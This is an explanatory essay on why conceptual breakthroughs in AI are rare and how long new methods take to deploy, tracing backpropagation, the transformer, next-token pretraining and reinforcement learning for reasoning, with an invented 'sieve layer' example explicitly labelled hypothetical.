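# Conceptual breakthroughs in AI: why they are rare and hard to predict, and how long a new method takes to deploy

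## What a conceptual breakthrough is, and the stages between an idea and its wide use

A conceptual breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) is a new idea about how to build or train AI systems that brings large gains and changes the direction of the field's work. The usual examples are the training of deep neural networks, the transformer (the network design behind today's chatbots) and reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Such ideas are rare, and most research improves an existing method or applies it to more data on larger computers. The results of that research can look just as dramatic to outsiders.

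### The basic machinery

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Numbers that represent the input, such as pixels or pieces of text, enter a first layer of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. A "deep" network has many layers. In training, a program runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and works out which way each weight should move to reduce that error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats the process many times. For a language model, the examples are ordinary text, and the task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word).

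All of this requires arithmetic. Researchers call the amount of calculation compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A developer uses compute once to train a model and a small amount more each time the model answers a user.

Network designs differ in how information travels from one token to another. Before 2017, the LSTM (long short-term memory network) dominated language tasks. It reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, so early details fade. The work is also hard to speed up, because the calculation for token 500 has to wait for token 499. Attention gets around the fading by scoring how relevant other tokens are to each token and blending in information from them in proportion to the scores. Dhar's *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a chicken that did not cross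 the road "because it was wet" or "because it was tired". Attention lets the network connect "it" to the road in the first sentence and to the chicken in the second.

The transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017, drops the running memory and relies on attention throughout. During training it can process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many small calculations in parallel. But doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of token pairs it must compare.

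Developers plan their spending with scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's error to its compute, size or training data. A simple form is *error = a × C^(−b)*, where *C* is compute and researchers fit the constants *a* and *b* to past training runs. If *b* is 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) compare large language models with the statistical translation systems of the 2000s, and find that those systems also needed twice the training text for each equal gain in quality. They add that a new paradigm can change the curve's coefficients. In this picture, a breakthrough moves the field to a new curve instead of further along the existing one, as more compute does.

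### Refinements, scale and products

In 2005 Franz Och of Google gave a keynote talk at a translation workshop. His results slide plotted accuracy against the number of training words, and the last system on it was trained on well over a trillion words, using more than a thousand processor cores. Saphra and colleagues, one of whom was in the room, recall that the audience believed years of its research had just become irrelevant. Google's system used the same method as its rivals, storing translations of short phrases and using counts of word sequences to pick a fluent combination. Google had trained it on far more text, so by the definition above the gain, though large, came from scale.

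The real change came about a decade later, when neural networks replaced the phrase tables. Within two years, as Saphra and colleagues tell it, neural systems swept the field's annual shared competitions. Google Translate switched in 2016, and research on the statistical method quickly faded. Here were a new idea, a large gain and a redirected field. The case is not pure, because neural translation also needed GPUs that earlier researchers had lacked. So the definition asks whether a new idea was necessary for the gain, and does not require that it was sufficient. (One can put a number on the idea's share by asking how much more compute the old method would have needed to match it, a measure known as compute-equivalent gain.)

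A refinement can be hard to tell from a breakthrough, because good refinements matter a great deal. For example, each unit in a neural network applies a simple function to the sum of its weighted inputs. Researchers long used functions whose curves flatten out at both ends, then switched to the ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive one unchanged. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) class this as a change of hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher chooses and the network does not learn, but note that many people consider it essential to the revival of deep learning. It still counts as a refinement here, because researchers who adopted the ReLU kept building the same kind of network, training it the same way and working on the same problems. But the line is a matter of judgement, and a small change may decide whether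 a larger idea works.

ChatGPT, which most people would name first if asked for a breakthrough in AI, relied largely on existing methods. When OpenAI (2022) launched it on 30 November 2022, the company wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, an instruction-following model released that January, with slight differences in data collection. Both were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several of a model's answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores are used to train the first. For ChatGPT, OpenAI started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022 and added dialogue data and a free chat interface.

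OpenAI's staff knew the method behind ChatGPT well but underestimated the demand for it. According to a press account that Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, some employees bet on how many people would try the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million in five days. It had an estimated 100 million users in January 2023, two months after launch, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023).

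Dhar counts pre-trained models such as GPT as a paradigm shift that turned AI from a set of single-purpose applications into a general-purpose technology. He says the deep neural network remains the guiding example of the new paradigm, as it was of the previous one, but a single model can now learn from text of every kind, with little curation, and apply what it learns to new tasks. Because his claim is about the models and not the chat interface, one can accept it and still date the shift to well before the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, which was a breakthrough in product.

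It did redirect research, however. Saphra and colleagues open their paper by describing language researchers in an "existential crisis" over its success. A product can evidently change a field's agenda without any new method, so the definition requires both a new idea that brings gains and a change in the field's direction.

### Kuhn's revolutions and the shared test

The term "paradigm" comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) for achievements that give a research community its model problems and solutions for a time. Under a paradigm, scientists do what Kuhn called normal science. They extend the accepted approach to new cases, make its measurements more precise and solve the puzzles it poses, without arguing over foundations. If enough puzzles remain unsolved despite these efforts, or an important one does for long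 enough, a sense of crisis sets in and rival approaches appear. A revolution occurs when an incompatible new paradigm replaces the old one, in whole or in part.

Normal science describes machine learning very well. Dotan and Milli observe that researchers committed to one type of model spend their time extending its uses and fixing its weaknesses, and when it fails they tend to blame the settings, the data or the lack of compute. The idea of a scientific revolution fits less well. A type of model is not a theory, so a new one does not refute an old one, and an engineer may keep using both. It is also not obvious that a crisis has to come before a revolution. Neural networks ended what Saphra and colleagues call a decade of "seemingly unbeatable growth" in statistical translation.

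Kuhn's account fits AI least well in how it describes the end of a contest between rival camps. Kuhn granted that if the camps shared one set of problems and one set of standards, they could settle the contest more or less by counting the problems each had solved, but he thought these conditions are "never met completely". In his account, the camps disagree about which questions matter and what counts as an answer (he called this incommensurability), so neither can prove its case to the other, and conversion is slow. Copernicus made few converts for almost a century after his death, and Newton's work took more than fifty years to gain general acceptance, particularly on the Continent.

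Machine learning comes unusually close to meeting Kuhn's conditions, by design. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarking to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, wanted to know whether the work it funded was making progress. It had researchers use public data to build systems for concrete problems, then scored the systems on examples the researchers had not seen. A modern benchmark has the same parts: a defined problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric and a public ranking. Researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best existing score. In 2016, even researchers who favoured phrase tables over neural networks had their systems judged on the same benchmarks.

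Dotan and Milli argue that the competition between methods is not very neutral. One method may do better with little data and another with plenty, so the choice of how much data to use partly decides which method wins. Their example is ImageNet, a database of over 14 million images. A deep network won its annual image classification contest in 2012. They argue that this win drew the field towards deep learning and also towards judging every method where data and compute are abundant, which is where deep learning does best. Evaluations can also favour the established method. Researchers warned as early as 2005 that BLEU, an automatic score based on the short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, might overrate phrase-based systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that even with a large, untainted and representative evaluation set, a score estimates a model's error only on that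 one problem, so any claim about progress on image classification in general needs further evidence.

These objections are sound, but most of the contrast with Kuhn still holds. A shared test doesn't settle which problems deserve attention, but it makes a large gain hard to deny. That probably largely explains why neural translation was accepted within a few years, while Copernicus's theory took generations. "Paradigm" is still a useful word for the methods, problems and standards that a research community takes for granted, as long as it is used without assuming the whole of Kuhn's theory.

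### Four dates

A new method passes through several stages before it reaches the public, and people who disagree about how long this takes are often measuring between different points. The table defines four dates to measure between and applies them to a hypothetical method, the "sieve layer", which lets a network discard most of a long text before it reads the rest closely.

| Date | What happens | The sieve layer (invented) |
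|---|---|---|
| Invention | Someone first publishes the method | June 2030: two students publish it, with results on small models |
| Demonstration | The method beats the established one on an accepted test | February 2032: another group beats a transformer with equal compute |
| Frontier adoption | A leading developer uses it in its main model | May 2033: a large company builds its new flagship with it |
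| Mass use | Millions of people receive the model's output | August 2033: the company makes that model the default in its chat app |

An adoption lag is the time between two of these dates, and it means little unless both are specified. The sieve layer reached mass use 38 months after its invention, 18 months after its demonstration, and three months after frontier adoption. All three figures are accurate, so an author can make adoption look slow or fast by choosing the starting date.

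The date of invention is often the least certain, because ideas build on earlier ones. Neural translation used a design in which one part of the network processes the sentence and another produces the translation. Saphra and colleagues credit a 2013 paper with reviving this design from a 1997 paper. Counting from the older paper adds sixteen years to the lag. The stages can also occur in a different order, since a company that invents a method and keeps it secret may use it in its main model before anyone publishes it.

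All four dates trace a method's path into the models that leading developers serve at scale, which is what "deployment" means from here on. The spread of AI products through offices, schools and factories is separate and usually slower. Dhar compares it to electricity, which took decades to pay off because firms had to replace motors, redesign factories and retrain workers. Users don't have to make changes like these when a developer adopts a new method. When Google Translate switched to neural networks, people typed into the same box as before. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but it used methods its maker already had, so its growth is poor evidence of how fast a new method could reach the leading models.

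To predict when AI systems will work differently, one must estimate both when the next conceptual breakthrough will come and how long the new method will then take to reach wide use. A breakthrough in 2028 with a five-year lag would reach wide use in 2033, and so would one in 2032 with a one-year lag. The first estimate also depends on whether the breakthrough is dated from its invention or its demonstration. The next one may already have been invented, in a paper that few people have read, but not yet demonstrated.

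## How past breakthroughs in machine learning came about

AI researchers largely overlooked backpropagation, the procedure used to train almost every neural network today, for over a decade. Several people worked it out separately, and one of them tried for years to interest AI researchers in it. Its history is the longest of the four in this section, which also covers the transformer, large-scale training on text, and reinforcement learning for reasoning. Each account considers what was new, which parts already existed, what was missing, and who expected the result.

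### The perceptron and the missing training rule

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort simple images by adjusting a single layer of weights. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of those weights could perform a sorting task, his training rule would find one in a finite number of steps. For many tasks, however, no such setting exists.

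A threshold unit switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. If it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, then weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 make it compute "and", which means it switches on only when both inputs are on. No weights will make it compute "exclusive or", which should be on when exactly one input is on. Each input alone would have to push the sum over the threshold, so both together would too. An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem, because it can switch the output off when both inputs are on. Researchers now call this a hidden unit.

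Researchers did not know how to train networks with several layers. A program can compare the network's output with the right answer, but it has no right answer for a hidden unit, so it is unclear which way that unit's weights should move. Olazaran's 1991 thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, based partly on interviews with the participants, shows that researchers understood this early on. A 1961 review used "exclusive or" to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. It noted that networks with several layers could compute any such function, but that no one had found a general way to teach the intermediate layers. In 1962 Rosenblatt proposed sending corrections backwards from the output and called this "back-propagating", but he had no theory of how such a system would perform. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford worked on the same problem. He told Olazaran that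 they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 he moved to adaptive antennas, where his single-layer method worked very well.

The popular version of this history gives the decisive role to *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT. They belonged to the rival symbolic school, whose members wrote rules and logic into programs instead of having machines learn from examples. In the book, they proved limits on what single-layer perceptrons can compute and offered an "intuitive judgement" that extending them to many layers would be sterile. Papert later acknowledged some hostility behind the work, and both men said they wanted to stop money and effort from going into perceptrons. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the two schools, describes the book as an excommunication and calls its consequences definitive.

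Widrow had already left the field when the book appeared in 1969, and a second large group, at the Stanford Research Institute, had also given up neural networks, so the dates don't fit the claim that the book killed the field. Minsky had been making his arguments at conferences since the late 1950s, and they may well have done harm before 1969, but Olazaran treats the book as the last contribution to a crisis already well under way. In a later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the official reading of the debate, that neural networks had to be abandoned, arose because the symbolic school needed to establish itself. Papert (1988) complained that the standard history had given him a role in a fairy tale. A simpler explanation for the decline is that researchers badly wanted a rule for training hidden units and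 could not find one.

### Backpropagation and its several discoverers

The rule that eventually worked gives each hidden unit a share of the blame for the errors at the output. In words:

*blame of a hidden unit = slope of the unit × sum of (connecting weight × blame of the output unit it feeds)*

Suppose a hidden unit feeds two output units through weights of 0.5 and 2, and those units have blame of 0.4 and 0.1. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. If the hidden unit's slope is 0.25, its blame is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, and the program uses that figure to adjust the unit's incoming weights. With more layers, the program repeats the step from each layer to the one before it. The backward pass takes about as much calculation as the forward pass.

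The slope measures how much a unit's output changes when its input changes slightly. Rosenblatt and Widrow had used units that jump from off to on at a threshold. Their slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the formula can't be used with them. Replacing the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve makes the formula usable. Terrence Sejnowski, who built one of the first notable applications, told Olazaran that the two functions look very similar but that mathematically "it's like night to day".

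Engineers had used mathematics closely related to backpropagation in control theory since the late 1950s. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the general method for computing derivatives by working backwards through a calculation, in a thesis about rounding errors. Neither he nor the control engineers were trying to train neural networks.

Paul Werbos took the idea of backpropagation to Marvin Minsky in 1970 or 1971, when he was a doctoral student at Harvard. He said that units with a smooth response would get around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. By Werbos's account, Minsky told him it was not promising. Minsky also remembered Werbos, and told the sociologist Mikel Olazaran that the idea was trivial, slow to converge and unable to learn anything difficult. Werbos then wrote a short, clear paper on multilayer perceptrons, but was told that it was not enough for a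 Harvard doctorate. His 1974 thesis applied the method to forecasting models in political science. Around 1981 he applied for money for a neural network project, and an official turned him down. According to Werbos, the same official later helped to fund the group that made the method famous.

That group included David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton, who published backpropagation with Ronald Williams in 1986. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France had described similar methods in 1985. Rumelhart said he had never heard of Werbos until well after his own work came out. Werbos suspected that his idea had spread by word of mouth, which nobody can now check. But Parker's and LeCun's work makes independent discovery easy to believe.

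Papert thought all this could have happened in 1970. He noted that the 1986 experiments were tiny and that anyone could have run them in the 1960s without much funding. One experiment trained a network to tell whether an even or odd number of its four inputs were on, which took 45,200 presentations of the examples. Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for this, and said that in the 1960s an efficient method meant one that needed a few thousand trials. Olazaran objects to the suggestion that the idea was obvious, since capable people had failed to find it. The computers of 1970 would probably have slowed the work but not prevented it, at least for toy problems. But most people were not thinking of smooth units, and there was no reward for pursuing the subject.

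### From 1986 to AlexNet

Backpropagation revived the field but, judged by the four dates, it still lacked a demonstration. In 1986 Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk to pronounce English text. It chose the right speech sound about 95% of the time on its training words and 78% of the time on a new passage. DECtalk, a commercial program built on hand-written rules, did better, but researchers were impressed that NETtalk had taken only a summer to develop, while DECtalk had taken many years.

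At Bell Labs in 1989, LeCun trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, to read handwritten zip codes. Banks later used such networks to read cheques. But his dataset held only 9,298 digits, and on data of that size the support-vector machine, a 1992 method that looks for the widest gap between two classes of examples, soon competed strongly with neural networks.

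The support-vector machine also had a guarantee that neural networks lacked. Its training problem is convex, which means that its error surface has a single valley and any route downhill leads to the best solution. A neural network's error surface has many valleys, and training may end in a poor one. One French researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues remembered reviewers rejecting neural network papers with no objection except that they were not convex. Institutional support for neural networks was very rare from 1995 to 2007. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio kept a small group going with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. When the main neural network conference refused their papers in 2007, they held their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel. LeCun gave a talk there called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", in which he argued that if a method worked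 without a guarantee, the theory was at fault.

LeCun said his networks did not beat the competition because there wasn't enough data, according to a colleague who had doubted that using ten layers was an improvement. Li Fei-Fei's ImageNet project supplied more data from 2009, using thousands of online workers to label the pictures. Its annual contest used 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Also in 2009, another group reported that graphics chips could train some networks up to 70 times faster.

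Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton combined these in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Their network, now known as AlexNet, had eight layers and about 60 million weights, and trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. In the 2012 contest, the correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky presented the result at a workshop that October. An eyewitness told Cardon and colleagues that Li asked LeCun there whether these models really differed from those he had invented in the 1980s, and that LeCun said they were exactly the same.

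The core of Krizhevsky and his colleagues' method, a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, was more than twenty years old. They made training several times faster by using the ReLU instead of an S-shaped activation function. They also used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not merely memorise its examples. A few groups had expected this result for years, but by one account most of the people in the room were astonished.

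### Layer-by-layer pretraining

In 2010 many of the people who believed in deep networks would have named a different breakthrough, the training method that Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published in 2006 in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*. Plain backpropagation had worked badly in networks with many layers, and the usual explanation was that training from random weights ended in a poor local minimum. The new method first found better starting weights, one layer at a time. It trained the first layer alone, without labels, to capture regularities in the raw data. It then held that layer fixed, trained the second layer on the first one's output, and continued upwards in the same way. It trained the whole stack together only at the end. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the resulting network had an error rate of 1.25%, against 1.4% for a support-vector machine.

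Bengio's group soon reported similar gains with a variant, and for some years layer-by-layer pretraining seemed to be what made deep learning possible. But in 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained a large, ordinary network on the same digits with plain backpropagation, a graphics card and many distorted copies of the training images, and reduced the error to 0.35%. That year Xavier Glorot and Bengio showed that much of the trouble with deep networks came from the size of the random starting weights and the shape of the S-curve, both of which are easy to change. A year later Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio found that networks with ReLUs did as well without pretraining as with it when they had plenty of labelled data.

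AlexNet used no layer-by-layer pretraining. Its developers left it out to keep the experiments simple, though they expected it to help. Within a few years, hardly anyone in image recognition used layer-by-layer pretraining.

The 2006 work produced real results. It helped most where labelled data were scarce, and it persuaded people to try deep networks again. But it worked around an obstacle that others later removed by simpler means. The researchers who knew deep networks best had wrongly judged one of their own ideas to be necessary, and they could only have learned this from experiments that left it out.

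(The next-token pretraining behind today's language models shares the name and the use of unlabelled data. It trains all the layers at once.)

### The transformer

Attention was first developed to fix a problem in neural translation. In early systems, one network read the source sentence and compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second network used that list to write the translation. These systems translated long sentences badly because a fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio kept the numbers for every source word and used attention to let the second network draw on them before it wrote each word of the translation.

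The repair raised the BLEU score on English to French translation from 17.8 to 26.8 for networks trained on sentences of up to fifty words. A good phrase-based system still scored 33.3, though most of the gap disappeared on sentences without rare words. Saphra and colleagues list this paper among several from translation research that changed all of machine learning. It was written as a paper about translation, and both of its networks still processed text one word at a time.

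Over the next three years, researchers applied attention more widely and began to ask what else a model needed. In 2016 Ankur Parikh, Jakob Uszkoreit and two colleagues at Google built a small model to predict whether one sentence follows from another. It used attention, ignored word order, and matched or beat much larger recurrent models. According to a note in the transformer paper, Uszkoreit then proposed replacing recurrence altogether with self-attention, in which the words of a sentence attend to one another.

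*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani, Uszkoreit and six colleagues, carried this out. Each token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The relevance of token B to token A depends on how well A's query matches B's key, and the output for A is an average of the values, weighted by relevance:

*output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Apart from the softmax, the formula consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics chips are good at. They can also process all the tokens at the same time, whereas an LSTM has to process them in order.

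Attention alone ignores word order, so without recurrence the model could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". "Attention Is All You Need" therefore added a signal to each token to mark its position. It also used shortcuts between layers, borrowed from image recognition, and a method of keeping the numbers in each layer within a steady range, both published in the two preceding years. Deep stacks of attention layers are hard to train without these two techniques.

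"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and demonstrated it in the same paper. After three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips, the model beat the best published results on English-to-German translation by more than two BLEU points. A month earlier, researchers at Facebook had published a translation network that replaced recurrence with convolution, also so that it could be trained in parallel. Recurrence was therefore already a known bottleneck, and somebody was likely to remove it. Few people expected that attention would be enough without it. The paper reported tests on translation and one grammar task, and described plans to try the design on images, audio and video. It did not claim that the transformer was the basis of a general-purpose AI system.

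### Next-token pretraining

Predicting the next word is one of the oldest tasks in the field. Claude Shannon described statistical models of English text in 1948, and speech recognisers used such models from the 1970s. As Saphra and colleagues point out, Google had trained one on two trillion tokens by 2007. GPT-3, which showed the value of large-scale pretraining in 2020, was trained on only about 300 billion, so a shortage of text had not been the obstacle. Google's earlier model was a table of how often word sequences occurred, used in its translation system, and the knowledge in it could not transfer to answering questions.

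Neural networks can carry such knowledge over, because training on text shapes layers that other tasks can reuse. In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google showed that an LSTM trained first on raw text and then on a labelled task did better than one trained on the task alone. Two other groups, also using LSTMs, reported larger gains from the same idea in early 2018. That June, Alec Radford and three colleagues at OpenAI published the first GPT in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained a transformer to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it briefly on each of twelve tasks. The model set new records on nine of them.

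At this point only the combination was new, and it was not clear that GPT had the right version of it. In October 2018 Google published BERT, a transformer that learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. It clearly beat GPT on tests of language understanding, and much of the field built on BERT for the next two years. OpenAI stayed with next-token prediction. In the GPT-2 paper (2019), Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform tasks it had seen in ordinary text, because doing so helps to predict the text. For example, if a web page gives an English sentence followed by its French translation, a model that can translate will predict the French better.

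*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* conjectures that the choice of next-word prediction as a training task was lucky, because the task happened to have the right difficulty and plenty of free data, and doing it well forced models to learn much else about the world. The history partly supports this, since the first GPT was meant only as a starting point for further training. But by 2019 OpenAI's researchers had written down why the approach might work, although they were still lucky that it did.

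Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues then measured how much scale helps, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020). They trained many transformers of different sizes and found that the error fell smoothly as models, data and compute grew, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. For model size, the error was proportional to *N^(−0.076)*, where *N* is the number of weights. A model a hundred times larger would have about 30% less error, provided that data and compute kept up. The network's proportions, such as the ratio of its depth to its width, hardly mattered. Researchers at Baidu had already reported similar curves for several tasks in 2017, and Saphra and colleagues cite one for speech recognition from 2003. Kaplan and colleagues added a reason to spend far more money on a single model.

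OpenAI published GPT-3 four months later, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The model had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Users could describe a task in plain text with a few examples, and the model would attempt it with no further training. Used this way, it scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, which was slightly better than a BERT model trained specifically for those tests and well below the record of 89. GPT-3 could attempt all of the accepted tests, which no specialised system could do, though specialised systems scored higher on many of them.

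The scaling laws forecast only the average error on the next token, and there is no formula for working out from that error whether a model can do three-digit addition or write passable news articles. People who trusted the curves expected a better model, but few of them could have said what it would be able to do.

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called 2012 to 2020 the "age of research" and 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling", as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. "Age of scaling" describes GPT-3 well but the whole period less well, because it leaves out a change in training method in 2024.

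### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time, solved 12%. Its scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the method.

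Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published one that worked. Its paper on DeepSeek-R1 describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which started from an ordinary pretrained model and had no examples of good reasoning to copy. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a simple program checks whether the final result is right. Each answer then receives a score relative to its group:

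*advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation*

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so relative to the group each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Over thousands of such steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of reasoning grew longer during training, and without being shown how, it started to go back and check its own work.

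Almost all of R1-Zero's method had precedents. In 1992 Ronald Williams, who had co-written the 1986 backpropagation paper, published the basic rule for strengthening whatever led to reward. In early 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that putting worked examples in a large model's prompt raised its score on one test of school mathematics from 18% to 57%. A few months later Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning, trains on the attempts that reach the right answer, and repeats. This is close to what R1-Zero does. DeepSeek had introduced the group-relative scoring in a mathematics model in February 2024.

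This may have taken until 2024 because the method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Under the formula, if all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. DeepSeek's researchers tested this indirectly by applying the same kind of training to a smaller model with 32 billion weights, which reached 47% on the AIME. A copy of the small model trained to imitate R1's written solutions reached 72.6%. The comparison does not isolate the cause, since the two models differed in both training data and training method, but it fits the view that reinforcement learning draws on abilities from pretraining and needs a strong starting point.

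The general direction surprised few specialists. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, and researchers had discussed for some time how to make models spend more computation on hard questions. The simplicity of the recipe was more surprising. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, as game-playing programs do, or relied on a second model that graded each step. DeepSeek tried both and reported that it could not make either work well at scale. On the day DeepSeek released R1, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described a similar recipe for its Kimi k1.5 model, also without tree search or step-by-step grading. It is not publicly known whether o1 was built the same way.

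### What the cases share

In all four cases, the central idea existed years before it succeeded. Backpropagation had been published several times before 1986, attention was three years old when it replaced recurrence, next-word prediction went back to the 1940s, and the reward rule behind R1 dated from 1992. Each idea succeeded when something it needed became available. Deep networks first needed a smooth unit, then labelled images, fast chips and better training tricks. The transformer needed chips that could make use of its parallelism. The two later breakthroughs each depended largely on the previous one. Next-token pretraining became far more productive once there were transformers to train, and reinforcement learning for reasoning needed the resulting pretrained models, which did not exist in 2016.

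People close to the work often predicted the right direction but got the details wrong. Hinton was right about deep networks but expected layer-by-layer pretraining to matter. Many who foresaw reasoning models expected them to use tree search. Outsiders usually noticed only when a result appeared on a test they already trusted. That took more than a decade for Werbos's idea, while R1 had the whole field's attention within days.

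Olazaran goes further, arguing that "discovery" is a status a community grants afterwards, once one side of a controversy has gathered enough allies, and that technical superiority is the outcome of such a contest, never its cause. This explains much of what happened to Werbos, who had a sound method but no allies. It explains AlexNet much less well, because its developers were outsiders to computer vision who won people over with an error rate eleven percentage points lower than anyone else's.

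All four cases are also successes picked with hindsight, which makes the pattern look more useful than it is. In 2005 a supporter of almost any neglected method could have said that it lacked only data and faster chips, and this happened to be true for neural networks.

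## Why few ideas bring large gains

Researchers at MIT tried to measure how much each change made to language models from 2012 to 2023 contributed to training efficiency. They estimate that one change, from the LSTM to the transformer, accounts for most of the gain.

### Compute-equivalent gain

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain of a new method as a function, *f(C)*, of the compute *C* used to train a model by the old method. The new method needs compute *C/f(C)* to train a model that performs equally well. For example, if the old method needs 10^20 FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^19 for the same performance, the gain at that budget is 4.

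They express the gain as a function of the compute budget because it can vary with that budget. Some methods reduce compute by the same factor on small and large models. Others have a scale-dependent gain, which grows or shrinks as compute increases, so testing them on a small model can give a very misleading estimate of their gain on a large one.

The measure covers only the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so it leaves out programs that run the same calculation faster and changes that stop large training runs from failing. The gain is undefined if the old method can't reach that level with any amount of compute. The MIT group's totals also exclude reinforcement learning for reasoning. The group cites a separate estimate that it was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer takes more compute to produce.

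### One large change and many small ones

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, in which a researcher replaces one component of a working system with an older version and measures how much worse the system gets. They used a transformer with 3.6 million weights and measured the compute each altered version needed to reach a fixed error. They tried several learning rates for each altered version, since the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of marking each token's position reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Different learning rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%. One of the largest gains, 1.87×, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers in each layer within a steady range.

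The gains also overlapped. When the group put four older components into one "retro" transformer, the product of the separate gains implied that the modern version would be about 3.5 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. From an LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes. For the same reason, multiplying the gains that separate papers report does not give the field's total progress.

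The group then trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

*error = floor + a × C^(−b)*

The floor is the error due to the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The exponent *b* was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To halve its error above the floor, the transformer therefore needs 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times as much compute, while the LSTM needs 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times as much. Each halving makes the transformer's compute advantage about 18 times larger.

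At the error level used in the ablations, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a lower error, it needed 29 times as much. At the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the curves imply about 77 times as much. The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so later refinements hardly changed the slope.

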